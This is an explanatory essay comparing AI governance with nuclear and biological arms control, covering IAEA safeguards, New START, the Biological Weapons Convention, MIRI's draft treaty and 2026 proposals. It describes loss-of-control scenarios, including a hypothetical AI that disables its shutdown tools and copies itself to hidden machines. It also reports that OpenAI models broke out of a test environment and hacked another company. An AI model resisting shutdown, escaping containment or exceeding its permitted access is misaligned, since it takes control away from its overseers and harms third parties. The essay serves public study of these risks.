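# Governing the risks of advanced machine learning, compared with nuclear and biological risk

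## The three dangers and the rules that govern them

In machine learning, a program learns a skill from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Companies now use it to build general-purpose AI models that write, program, reason and operate computers for their users. Some developers of these models, academics and politicians rank the technology with nuclear war and engineered pandemics as a danger to all of humanity. Governments have been making rules for biological weapons since the 1920s and for nuclear weapons since the 1940s. Their rules for AI are only a few years old, and people debating what to add often cite the older rules as a model or a warning.

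### Terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm worldwide, which humanity may survive. The 1918 influenza pandemic was a global catastrophe that killed tens of millions of people, but it did not come close to causing human extinction.

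A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. To train a model, a developer runs enormous quantities of text and other data through it and repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its output. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, written as a power of ten (10^26 is a hundred trillion trillion). Developers can estimate this number before training starts, so it is convenient for lawmakers to use when deciding whom a rule covers.

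People who worry about catastrophic harm from AI are usually worried about either misuse or loss of control. Misuse is harm that a person does with an AI system on purpose. For example, someone with no laboratory training might use a model's guidance to grow a dangerous virus and then release it. Loss of control is harm from an AI system acting against its developers' intentions in a way they cannot stop. Suppose a company, meaning no harm, puts an AI system in charge of its computer network, and the system disables the tools for switching it off and copies itself to machines that the staff cannot find.

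*Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) summarises why the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton takes loss of control seriously. AI systems pursue sub-goals on the way to a final task, and more power helps with almost any task, so a capable system may come to seek power whatever its task. The worry is greatest for superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental work. McNamara notes that other experts see little hard evidence of an existential danger.

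### The nuclear bargain

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) dates from 1968, more than two decades after the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international ownership of atomic energy. It rests on an exchange between states that had nuclear weapons and states that did not. Its text, which the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) publishes as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, is only a few pages long.

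The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States qualify. They promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help others to make them. Every other party promises never to make or acquire such weapons and accepts inspection of all its nuclear material. In return, Article IV protects its right to peaceful nuclear energy, including a share in the exchange of equipment and know-how. Under Article VI, all parties, including the nuclear-weapon states, undertake to negotiate in good faith towards an end to the arms race and disarmament. States without nuclear weapons have long complained that Article VI sets no deadline or numbers.

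The treaty gives countries that want to import reactor fuel a commercial reason to accept inspections. No party may supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for processing or producing it, to a non-nuclear state unless inspections cover the material. In 1995 the parties agreed to keep the treaty in force indefinitely, but a party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

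### Declare, count, inspect

Verification is how one party checks that another keeps an agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna verifies compliance with the NPT through accounting and inspections called safeguards. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Basics*, the process starts when each state declares to the agency what types of nuclear material it has, how much, where, and for what purpose.

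Then inspectors check the declaration against the material. The IAEA compares this to a bank audit in *Verification and other safeguards activities*. Inspectors check a facility's books against what the government reported, then confirm that the material is physically there. They count and weigh items and measure their radiation with detectors. They also take small samples for laboratory analysis, which destroys the samples but is very accurate. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has opened a container or moved its contents. Inspectors can also collect environmental samples at a facility, because traces of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium may reveal work the state never declared.

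The IAEA plans its inspections around the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a first bomb, which it puts at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. These amounts are small, but large enough to track by weighing the material and keeping records.

The IAEA's *Safeguards explained* describes a yearly cycle in which the agency gathers information about a state, designs an approach for it, inspects it and draws a formal conclusion. In 2025 its staff made nearly 3,000 field verifications at more than 1,400 sites and reached conclusions for 179 of the 190 states where safeguards applied, according to Sada El-Balad's account of the agency's annual report, *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*. They also maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to figures the agency showed at a conference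 covered in Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

Those conclusions vary in strength. An agreement that covers all of a country's nuclear material lets the IAEA check what the government has declared. The agency relies on a further agreement, the additional protocol, to look properly for anything undeclared. The protocol gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Sada El-Balad reports that 138 states have both agreements in force. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of them. For the other 63, it could conclude this only about declared material, because it was still looking for anything undeclared.

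Inspectors also need the state's permission to enter. Iran has kept them out of the nuclear sites that the United States and Israel bombed in June 2025, and in November 2026 four Western governments were still pressing it to let them in, as Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*.

Safeguards do not cover the weapons of the five nuclear-weapon states. Those governments let the IAEA check material at selected civil facilities under voluntary agreements, and the agency has no authority over how many warheads they build.

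### Limits on the arsenals

Washington and Moscow dealt with warheads through a series of bilateral treaties that began in 1972. The last was New START, signed in 2010. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, meaning long-range weapons ready for use, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) gives the other main terms: a limit of 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not, and the right of each country to inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. The treaty did not limit stored warheads or short-range weapons.

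Verification of the treaty stopped well before its limits ended. Inspections ceased in 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, saying that Russia could not admit American inspectors while NATO governments sought its defeat in Ukraine. Russia also stopped sending the data that the treaty required, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), though both governments said they were still observing its limits. For three years, each relied on its own intelligence services to judge whether the other was telling the truth.

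The New START treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the US and Russian arsenals, the world's two largest, without binding limits for the first time in more than half a century. Putin had offered to respect the treaty's limits for another year. President Trump turned the offer down, according to *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), an Arms Control Today editorial by the head of a group that campaigns for arms control. The Trump administration holds that a treaty without China no longer makes sense, but China has refused to join while its arsenal is so much smaller. Estimates give the United States and Russia about 4,000 warheads each, about 1,700 of them deployed, and China just over 600, though China is building quickly.

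On 19 November 2026 the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits, as Arms Control Today noted in *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). A day later Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there was no basis for expecting talks soon, as RTVE reported in *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares"* (2026).

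The United States and Russia still carry out a range of modest risk-reduction measures from the Cold War, as the European Council on Foreign Relations points out in *From declaration to feasibility* (2026). They warn each other before certain missile launches, and each keeps a communications centre staffed around the clock. On 11 September 2001 the United States used its centre to assure the Russian government that the American military alert was not aimed at Russia. China has a launch-warning agreement with Russia but none with the United States.

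The NPT remains in force, with 191 parties, but its last three review conferences have ended without an agreed document, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The conferences take place about every five years, and the latest closed in New York on 22 May 2026. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put the final draft to the delegates because he could see that it would fail. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, trace the deadlock mainly to a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The American delegation insisted on keeping the sentence, and Iran refused to accept it. Iran also objected that the drafters had cut a passage condemning the attacks on its inspected facilities.

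Despite their quarrels, the five nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove specific commitments on disarmament from the draft. An early reference to keeping nuclear weapons under human control was also dropped. None of this changes anyone's legal duties. The next review conference is due in 2031.

### Biological weapons and dangerous research

In a letter to Albert Einstein about the hydrogen bomb, Bertrand Russell warned that "the dangers of bacteriological warfare may before long become just as great" (quoted in Sundaram 2023, *Existential Risk and Science Governance*). The Geneva Protocol of 1925 already prohibited the use of germ weapons in war. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, also bans possessing them. The nearly 190 states now party to it may never develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep germs or toxins of a type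 or in a quantity that peaceful or protective work does not justify, or any device for using them as weapons. The ban applies equally to every party.

The ban is hard to police because it depends on purpose. A vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory can hold the same strain of anthrax, and the difference is what the staff intend to do with it. There is also no biological counterpart to the 25 kilograms of uranium, because a few cells can grow into a large stock in days, and a technician can destroy that stock in an afternoon.

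The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. A state that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. After evidence of secret Soviet and Iraqi programmes emerged, governments began negotiating a verification protocol in Geneva in 1995. The draft would have required states to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, and to accept visits and investigations by a new international organisation. The Chemical Weapons Convention has had such a body since 1997.

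In July 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol for verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. Its delegation argued that inspections would not catch a determined cheat and would expose American biodefence work and drug companies' trade secrets. The talks required consensus, so they collapsed, and governments have not agreed on a protocol since. The convention has a support office in Geneva with a handful of staff. States are meant to file yearly returns on their laboratories, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks, but roughly half do. In 2022 the parties set up a working group to re-examine compliance and verification before their next review conference, due by 2027.

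Day-to-day control of dangerous biology therefore falls to national authorities, and much of it began with scientists. In the early 1970s, researchers in California learned to join DNA from different organisms. Sundaram describes how Paul Berg of Stanford and colleagues asked their field to put off certain experiments until a conference could discuss them, although nobody had yet been harmed. As far as anyone can tell, the field complied. The conference met at Asilomar, California, in 1975. The participants, about 150 molecular biologists with a few lawyers and one bioethicist, agreed to match containment to the estimated risk of each experiment and to defer the most hazardous ones. Their recommendations became the basis for much of the later regulation in the United States and elsewhere, though the conference had left biological warfare off its agenda.

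American rules on dangerous pathogens are the strictest of the controls that followed. Under a 2002 law, a laboratory must register with the government before holding any of several dozen listed germs and toxins, such as anthrax and Ebola virus. The FBI vets the staff, and federal inspectors visit. This is a form of licensing, because laboratories may not hold these materials until an authority permits it.

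Rules on risky experiments are looser. The main concern is gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a pathogen in ways that may make it deadlier or more contagious, often to learn how a natural outbreak could develop. American oversight of such work has mostly been a condition of federal funding, so privately funded laboratories have largely been exempt. In May 2025, shortly before a 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days. The order also cut off federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function work in countries such as China and Iran.

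Screening DNA orders is the newest of these controls. Commercial suppliers make DNA to order and send it by post. In 2017 Canadian researchers announced that they had rebuilt horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from fragments ordered this way for about $100,000. Suppliers that screen compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check who is buying. Many large suppliers have done so voluntarily since 2009. An American framework of 2024 required federally funded scientists to buy only from suppliers that screen, but the executive order of May 2025 sent that back for revision too, within 90 days. The deadlines for revising the rules on risky research and on DNA orders both passed, and neither set of rules had been replaced by the start of 2026. Britain has voluntary guidance. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a law that would make screening compulsory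 in the European Union.

### Artificial intelligence beside them

No treaty limits the development of AI. A Council of Europe convention that opened for signature in 2024 concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not limit what anyone may train. The European Union and several American states have passed laws on AI, which mostly require developers to assess risks, publish safety plans or report incidents. Leading companies have made voluntary commitments to governments, and governments have held summits and bilateral talks. When Presidents Biden and Xi met in November 2023, they agreed only to more dialogue on AI, which McNamara calls a nebulous outcome. McNamara also notes that governments build and closely guard nuclear weapons, while private companies lead the development of AI and sell it to the public. AI is a general-purpose technology, used across the whole economy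 like electricity.

| | Nuclear | Biological | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What is controlled** | Plutonium and enriched uranium, by weight. Until February 2026, also American and Russian deployed warheads, missiles and bombers | Weapons, by purpose. Under national rules, also listed pathogens, some experiments and some DNA orders | Nothing by treaty. Under some laws, the conduct of developers above a given level of training compute or revenue |
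| **Who owns it** | Governments own the weapons; governments and power companies own the reactors | Universities, hospitals, companies and government laboratories | Mostly private companies |
| **Who inspects** | The IAEA, for civil material. Nobody has inspected American or Russian arsenals under New START since 2020 | No international body. National agencies inspect some laboratories | No international body. Government institutes test some models, largely by agreement with developers |
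| **What a violation looks like** | Missing material, an undeclared plant, traces of enriched uranium where there should be none | Much the same organisms and equipment as in lawful research, held for a hostile purpose | Under national law, a missing safety plan or an unreported incident. No agreed international definition |
| **What peaceful use is worth** | About a tenth of the world's electricity, plus medical isotopes | Vaccines, medicines, diagnostics and improved crops | Potentially a share of nearly all economic activity, with no settled estimate |

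## The case for international control on the nuclear model

Some researchers, politicians and AI developers want governments to limit AI by treaty and to inspect the chips that train it, much as the IAEA inspects uranium. They argue that a capable enough AI system could do irreversible harm worldwide, and that competition keeps any one developer or state from slowing down alone. They say building such a system takes large numbers of specialised chips, which are scarce and hard to make, like the plutonium and enriched uranium in a bomb. They conclude that states can agree on a limit and check on one another by monitoring the chips.

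The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, has drafted a treaty based on this reasoning. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the argument and the draft.

### From the danger to the chips

Scher and colleagues worry most about loss of control. They think humanity would probably survive the other dangers they list, such as economic upheaval, engineered pathogens or an AI-equipped police state, but might not survive superintelligent systems that permanently took power away from people. They doubt that anyone can prevent this in time, because developers make models through training, which sets billions of internal numbers. Engineers cannot reliably read a goal off those numbers or write one in by hand. Researchers call the work of making AI systems pursue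 what people intend "alignment", and MIRI thinks this work is far behind.

Readers can accept the first step without sharing that pessimism. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, because nuclear regulators already require costly precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

The second step explains why they want a treaty and not just a national law. If the United States paused alone, they estimate, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but did nothing about other countries, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have also signed on to the view that no single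 laboratory can risk stepping back.

Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, does not accept this as an excuse. "The race is not a law of nature. It is the product of choices," he told the UN Security Council in September 2026 (quoted in Scripps News, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). At the same meeting, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that his company had slowed down on its own before and would do so again. So the second step is too strong if it means that a company can never slow down by itself. A government could also restrain all the companies under its laws at once, so that none would lose ground to a domestic rival. The case for a treaty rests on the remaining problem of foreign rivals.

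The third step compares chips to uranium. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Training a frontier model takes thousands of these chips. Algorithms and data are much harder to track, because anyone can copy them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the bottlenecks in the chip supply chain to create a "pause button". Regulators would register chips, check who buys them, and eventually require hardware that blocks training beyond a set limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that some of the hardware controls are not ready to use.

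Guarding chips is still less effective than guarding uranium. Chips give off no radiation, so a hidden stock is harder to detect. Unlike a bomb, a trained model is a file that can be copied and sent electronically, so once someone has leaked or published it, others can run it without repeating the training.

Better algorithms also keep reducing the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, whereas physics keeps the amount of uranium-235 in a simple bomb roughly where it was in 1945. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed falls threefold every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today could be matched with 10^22 in a little over four years. Inspectors who watched only the largest computers would soon miss smaller ones that could train equally capable models. A lasting agreement, the fourth step, would therefore have to keep lowering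 the compute limit or restrict research into better algorithms, and MIRI proposes both.

### The plan of 1946

Governments have considered handing a whole technology to an international body before. In early 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and the new United Nations had just set up a commission on atomic energy. A committee led by Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, asked a group of consultants to work out an American position. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power agency, led the group, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer was its most influential member.

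The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, published in March, argued that inspection alone would not work. If countries kept their own uranium mines and enrichment plants, each would be close to being able to build a bomb, and inspectors would have to catch governments with strong reasons to cheat. The report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or control the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant able to make material for bombs. Countries could do safer work, such as medical research, under licence from the authority. If a government seized one of the authority's plants, other countries would see it and have time to respond.

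Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen as the American delegate, presented a stricter version to the UN in June. He wanted swift punishment for violators. He also wanted no Security Council veto on atomic matters, as ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* (2024) recounts. (ControlAI is a group that campaigns for similar controls on AI.) The United States would give up its bombs only once the control system was working.

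The Soviet Union considered this a poor exchange. It would have had to open its territory and give up its own bomb programme while the Americans still had both bombs and the knowledge of how to make them. It would also have lost its veto in a United Nations where the United States could usually find a majority. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with governments banning and destroying the bombs first and working out controls later. The commission approved the American plan at the end of 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan never took effect, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

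*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), by the political scientist Sophia Hatz, surveys how AI researchers have interpreted this episode. The fullest treatment in the survey is by Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), who blame the failure on the growing hostility of the Cold War, reluctance to give up sovereignty, excessive secrecy and political manoeuvring in Washington. Yet they find it somewhat encouraging that, for a few years after 1944, leaders of great powers seriously discussed giving up a decisive weapon, which would have sounded naive at almost any other time. They infer that a shock from a new technology can briefly make radical proposals respectable, and that people who want international control of AI should be ready for such a moment. They also warn that secrecy damages both a government's own deliberation and the trust that rivals need. They acknowledge that drawing all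 these lessons from a single case is a weakness.

Boudreaux and colleagues, also in Hatz's survey, draw a less hopeful lesson. They think the Soviet government rejected the plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and that a rival will view any AI proposal that preserves one country's lead the same way. In their view, the NPT succeeded two decades later because by then each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. They doubt that the major powers will limit AI together until they have a comparable understanding of what they would gain from restraint.

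The two lessons are compatible, but they call for different preparations. If Zaidi and Dafoe are right, it is worth having a treaty text ready. But if Boudreaux and colleagues are also right, the text will go unused until the US and Chinese governments each believe that winning the race would endanger the winner too.

### How far the comparison goes

Hatz searched academic databases and the web, followed up references, and found 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover four problem areas. The first is the early years of a powerful technology, as when scientists could foresee the atomic bomb before it existed. The second is strategy between rival powers, and the third is international institutions and agreements. The fourth, which has the most recent work, is national safety rules, with lessons drawn from the regulation of nuclear power stations.

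Many of these researchers see the same similarities between AI and nuclear technology. Both came out of scientific breakthroughs, have peaceful and military uses, matter greatly to the balance of power and could do harm on a vast scale. The researchers also agree on many of the differences. AI is software, which is hard to see and easy to copy. It changes faster than institutions do, and private companies lead its development. AI has also had no disaster like Hiroshima to convince governments that the danger is real.

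Hatz replies to critics of the comparison that much of the work on it does not depend on the two technologies being alike. Nuclear strategists developed a vocabulary for deterrence and stability that helps describe how an AI race would differ from a nuclear one. Past failures are useful as warnings. For example, Ord (2022) points out that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its extraordinary security, and concludes that a leading AI developer should not put off safety work in the hope of keeping a long secret lead. Precedents such as the Baruch Plan also make it easier to discuss bold ideas without embarrassment.

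This is a fair defence of studying nuclear history, but it only modestly supports nuclear-style control of AI. Hatz searched for work that already draws lessons from the nuclear case, so most people in the sample were bound to find the comparison worthwhile. A comparison can also be useful for showing that a policy will fail, which is how many of the works that discuss an "IAEA for AI" use it.

### MIRI's draft treaty

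Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed a ban on developing any AI system above an agreed amount of computing power, and negotiations to create an agency to enforce it. MIRI's draft treaty has the same core but is much more detailed. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the draft's fifteen articles.

The parties would promise not to build superintelligence or let anyone under their jurisdiction build it. Since nobody knows how much training would produce it, the draft sets limits well below the present frontier:

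| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10^22 operations | Free |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Needs advance approval, and inspectors may monitor it |
| Training with more than 10^24 operations | Forbidden, apart from authorised exceptions such as medical or safety work |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 operations | Forbidden, with the same exceptions |
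| Owning a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s | Only in a monitored facility |

These limits are severe. By 2025, developers had already trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 operations, ten times the ceiling. People could keep using those models but could not make better ones by training at that scale.

The limit on chips is meant to make the limit on training enforceable. Sixteen H100s, which cost about half a million dollars in 2025, can perform roughly 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. Even running nonstop at full speed, which no real training run achieves, they would need two years to reach 10^24 operations. Secretly breaking the main ban would therefore take either years or a much larger cluster, which inspectors would be more likely to find. The lower threshold of 10^22 is far easier to evade, because the same chips could pass it in about a week.

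An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would run the system by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under the council would track chips from the factory onwards, monitor the facilities that hold them and update the limits. A developer planning a run in the middle band would have to hand over its code, give inspectors supervised access to its data and use only approved methods. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be in the building and agree in writing before the run could start. The technical body could halt the run if the model began to show worrying abilities.

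The draft also restricts research on more efficient training and better chips, to slow the fall in the compute that dangerous models need. Scher and colleagues dislike this part of their plan and say that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. The later section on verification covers how well these checks would work.

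A party under suspicion would have five days to answer. If the council confirmed a violation, it could demand closer monitoring or the surrender of chips, or call for sanctions. Parties could also freeze assets, ban travel and, as a last resort, launch cyberattacks or military strikes on the facility involved. The draft permits such action against countries that never signed, and it presumes that anyone training above the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. A state using force would have to limit the damage, explain itself publicly and stop once the project stopped. The council would review whether the attack had been necessary.

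A weakness of MIRI's draft is that it gives each great power a veto, which Baruch wanted to take away. Because decisions generally require consensus, the United States or China could block an inspection or a finding against itself. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence services and threats, or leave the agreement. Leaving requires twelve months' notice, compared with three under the NPT, and the departing state must cooperate while the others make sure it cannot build superintelligence. It is hard to imagine either power submitting to that. But both would probably refuse to sign a treaty without these vetoes, and Baruch's attempt to remove the veto failed in 1946.

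Scher and colleagues argue against waiting until the danger is clearer, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. A treaty is also much harder to enforce once such a model exists, since governments would then have to control its use as well as its training. Every year of delay also puts more chips in more places. They expect the halt to last until superintelligence can be made safe, potentially decades. They acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist, and suggest smaller steps first, such as a hotline between Washington and Beijing and advance notice of large training runs.

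### Who would gain power

In 1946 the Soviets objected that control would lock in the leader's advantage. MIRI's draft does better on this point than the Baruch Plan. The same ceiling would bind American and Chinese developers from the same day, and neither country would be allowed to keep building what the other had given up. Whoever had the best models at the time would keep them but could not extend their lead through further large-scale training. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the loss of America's technological lead as a drawback of their proposal, and it makes the plan easier for China to accept but harder for the United States.

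Third countries have more to complain about. The council can admit new members only if both founders agree. A university laboratory in Brazil would need American and Chinese approval for an experiment that could be done on sixteen chips in a week or two, and countries outside the treaty would lose access to advanced chips altogether. Hatz notes that critics make a similar complaint about plans for a club of advanced states, and about the nuclear order, which gives a few countries privileges that many others lack.

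The NPT made that division tolerable by offering peaceful nuclear technology in return. Some proposals for AI include a similar offer. ControlAI wants the international body to fund safe and beneficial uses of AI, so that every member has a stake in the system. O'Keefe (2024), which Hatz also reviews, suggests "Chips for Peace", in which participating countries would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI widely and restrict supplies to countries that stayed out. MIRI's draft protects the use of existing models and allows narrow applications such as medical diagnosis. A poor country with few chips of its own may benefit less from permission to use AI than from help in getting it.

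Another fear is that governments would abuse these controls at home. A state that registers chips, reads training code and tracks researchers has powers that would be useful to an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues accept this, but think the alternative is worse. They argue that on the present path a private company will probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, and that between one and ten people would control it. They add that the American government already inspects nuclear facilities, restricts the publication of some nuclear research and carries out extensive surveillance. Their argument depends on their forecast. If superintelligence is close, a chip registry is a minor burden compared with such a concentration of power, but people who think it is distant or impossible would be accepting new surveillance, and a new legal ground for military strikes,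 for very little benefit.

### An "IAEA for AI"

A weaker proposal is more popular with governments. In 2023 the leaders of OpenAI suggested an international agency modelled on the IAEA, and in September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland took up a version of it. They want developers to test models before release and submit to independent audits, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. UN members would also work towards an institution that could set standards, help with verification and bring countries together when AI systems reach certain levels of capability. The Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared it to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, an article in IPS Journal, reports that more than 20 other countries support the proposal.

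This plan does not cap training, restrict research or punish anyone. A meeting held at a capability threshold might lead to a limit or only to a public statement. By contrast, MIRI's draft would stop the training first and let the inspectors decide what to permit.

The studies in Hatz's review raise several objections to copying the IAEA. The agency has had trouble enforcing its findings even with uranium, which inspectors can weigh. Software is harder to track, and it may change faster than an agency can write rules for it. Many of the researchers would prefer to combine features of several institutions, including those for aviation safety and climate science.

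Another difficulty is that the IAEA verifies promises that states have made elsewhere, above all in the NPT, and an AI agency would have nothing comparable to verify if no state had promised to limit AI. Supporters can reply that the agency can come before the treaty. Governments agreed the IAEA's statute in 1956, twelve years before the NPT, and the agency already had inspectors and procedures when the treaty required inspections. An AI agency that began with testing standards and incident reports might grow in the same way, provided its members eventually agreed on limits.

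### Who wants limits in 2026

Public appeals for a halt predate the recent proposals from governments. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed when CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* covered it. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the international chemical weapons inspectorate, also cite the governance of nuclear weapons and infectious disease as a precedent for AI.

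Some of the support came from inside the industry. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Earlier that month, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. In the letter, which the blogger thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the employees warn that AI may soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing that work.

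The signatories do not ask anyone to slow down yet, and their letter contains no cap, treaty or inspectorate. This helped it attract people who disagree about the danger. Dean Ball of OpenAI signed it, saying he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but that there should be a plan for one. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief scientist also signed, and both companies endorsed the letter. By one rough count in thezvi's post, the signatories made up about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. The letter is good evidence that many senior people want the option of a slowdown, but weak evidence of what most employees think.

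Nate Soares of MIRI found the wording too soft. He argued that if engineers disagreed over whether a bridge had a 2–20% or a 90% chance of collapse, the authorities would close it, and nobody would open a joint statement by praising the commutes it might allow.

In September Altman and Amodei took their concerns to the UN Security Council. "We could lose control of the future to AI," Altman said, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He asked for international standards for measuring capabilities and risks, rapid reporting of incidents and secure channels between governments. Amodei proposed starting with agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, along with shared methods for testing models. Both said their companies would slow down if safety required it. These requests are much closer to the Norwegian and Finnish plan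 than to MIRI's. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age, but neither executive asked for an international authority with power over chips or a ceiling on training.

Some American politicians want to go further. Senator Bernie Sanders, who introduced a bill the same day to ban superintelligence, urged President Trump to negotiate a pause with China's president, Xi Jinping, as Reagan had negotiated with Gorbachev over nuclear weapons. A day earlier, Trump had told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" what he called a globalist scheme to control AI, according to The Journal's *'We will slow down as much as necessary'*.

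The two countries that would have to lead any treaty gave the Security Council different reasons for caution. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to pause development or constrain it with new global structures. *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, favoured stronger regulation and cross-border cooperation but warned against exclusive technological blocs and "digital hegemony". Fu also urged countries to promote open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. This would be awkward to combine with a regime built on controlling chips, because a government cannot recall a model once people around the world have copies.

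## The case for norms and standards instead of nuclear-style control

Many specialists in arms control and technology policy think the nuclear comparison misleads AI policymakers. Most of them still want rules for AI, but they would model them on the oversight of aircraft, medicines and banks, where governments try to make an industry safer without capping its growth.

Gibbons (2026) points out in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that the nuclear comparison also encourages people who want to develop AI faster. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a race to advanced AI modeled on the Manhattan Project, and in February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". In *Against historic normalization*, the historian Adam Tooze (2026) objects that the comparison reassures people that AI will turn out well too, because they remember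 the nuclear arms race as something governments managed.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Nuclear technology has only a few important uses, and nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, so the world gives up fairly little by strictly controlling the technology. AI is a general-purpose technology, and most of its value will probably come from ordinary commercial work. For this reason, AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects governing AI with controls designed to stop a weapon from spreading. The article adds that even a crude atomic bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the strategic value of AI rises gradually with performance, so there is no obvious point at which a model should be forbidden. It allows that superintelligence might be an exception, but calls the idea ambiguous and unproven.

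Supporters of a treaty can reply that a limit on training need not restrict use. MIRI's draft would let everyone keep using existing models. Electricity is a general-purpose technology too, and governments still license nuclear power stations. A limit can also work without marking a natural boundary. New START set its limit at 1,550 warheads, though nothing special happens at that number. The main drawback of a training cap is that people lose the benefits of the models nobody gets to build, and this loss grows with time. The objection is strong against the decades-long halt that MIRI expects, but much weaker against a one-year pause or a licence for the few largest training runs.

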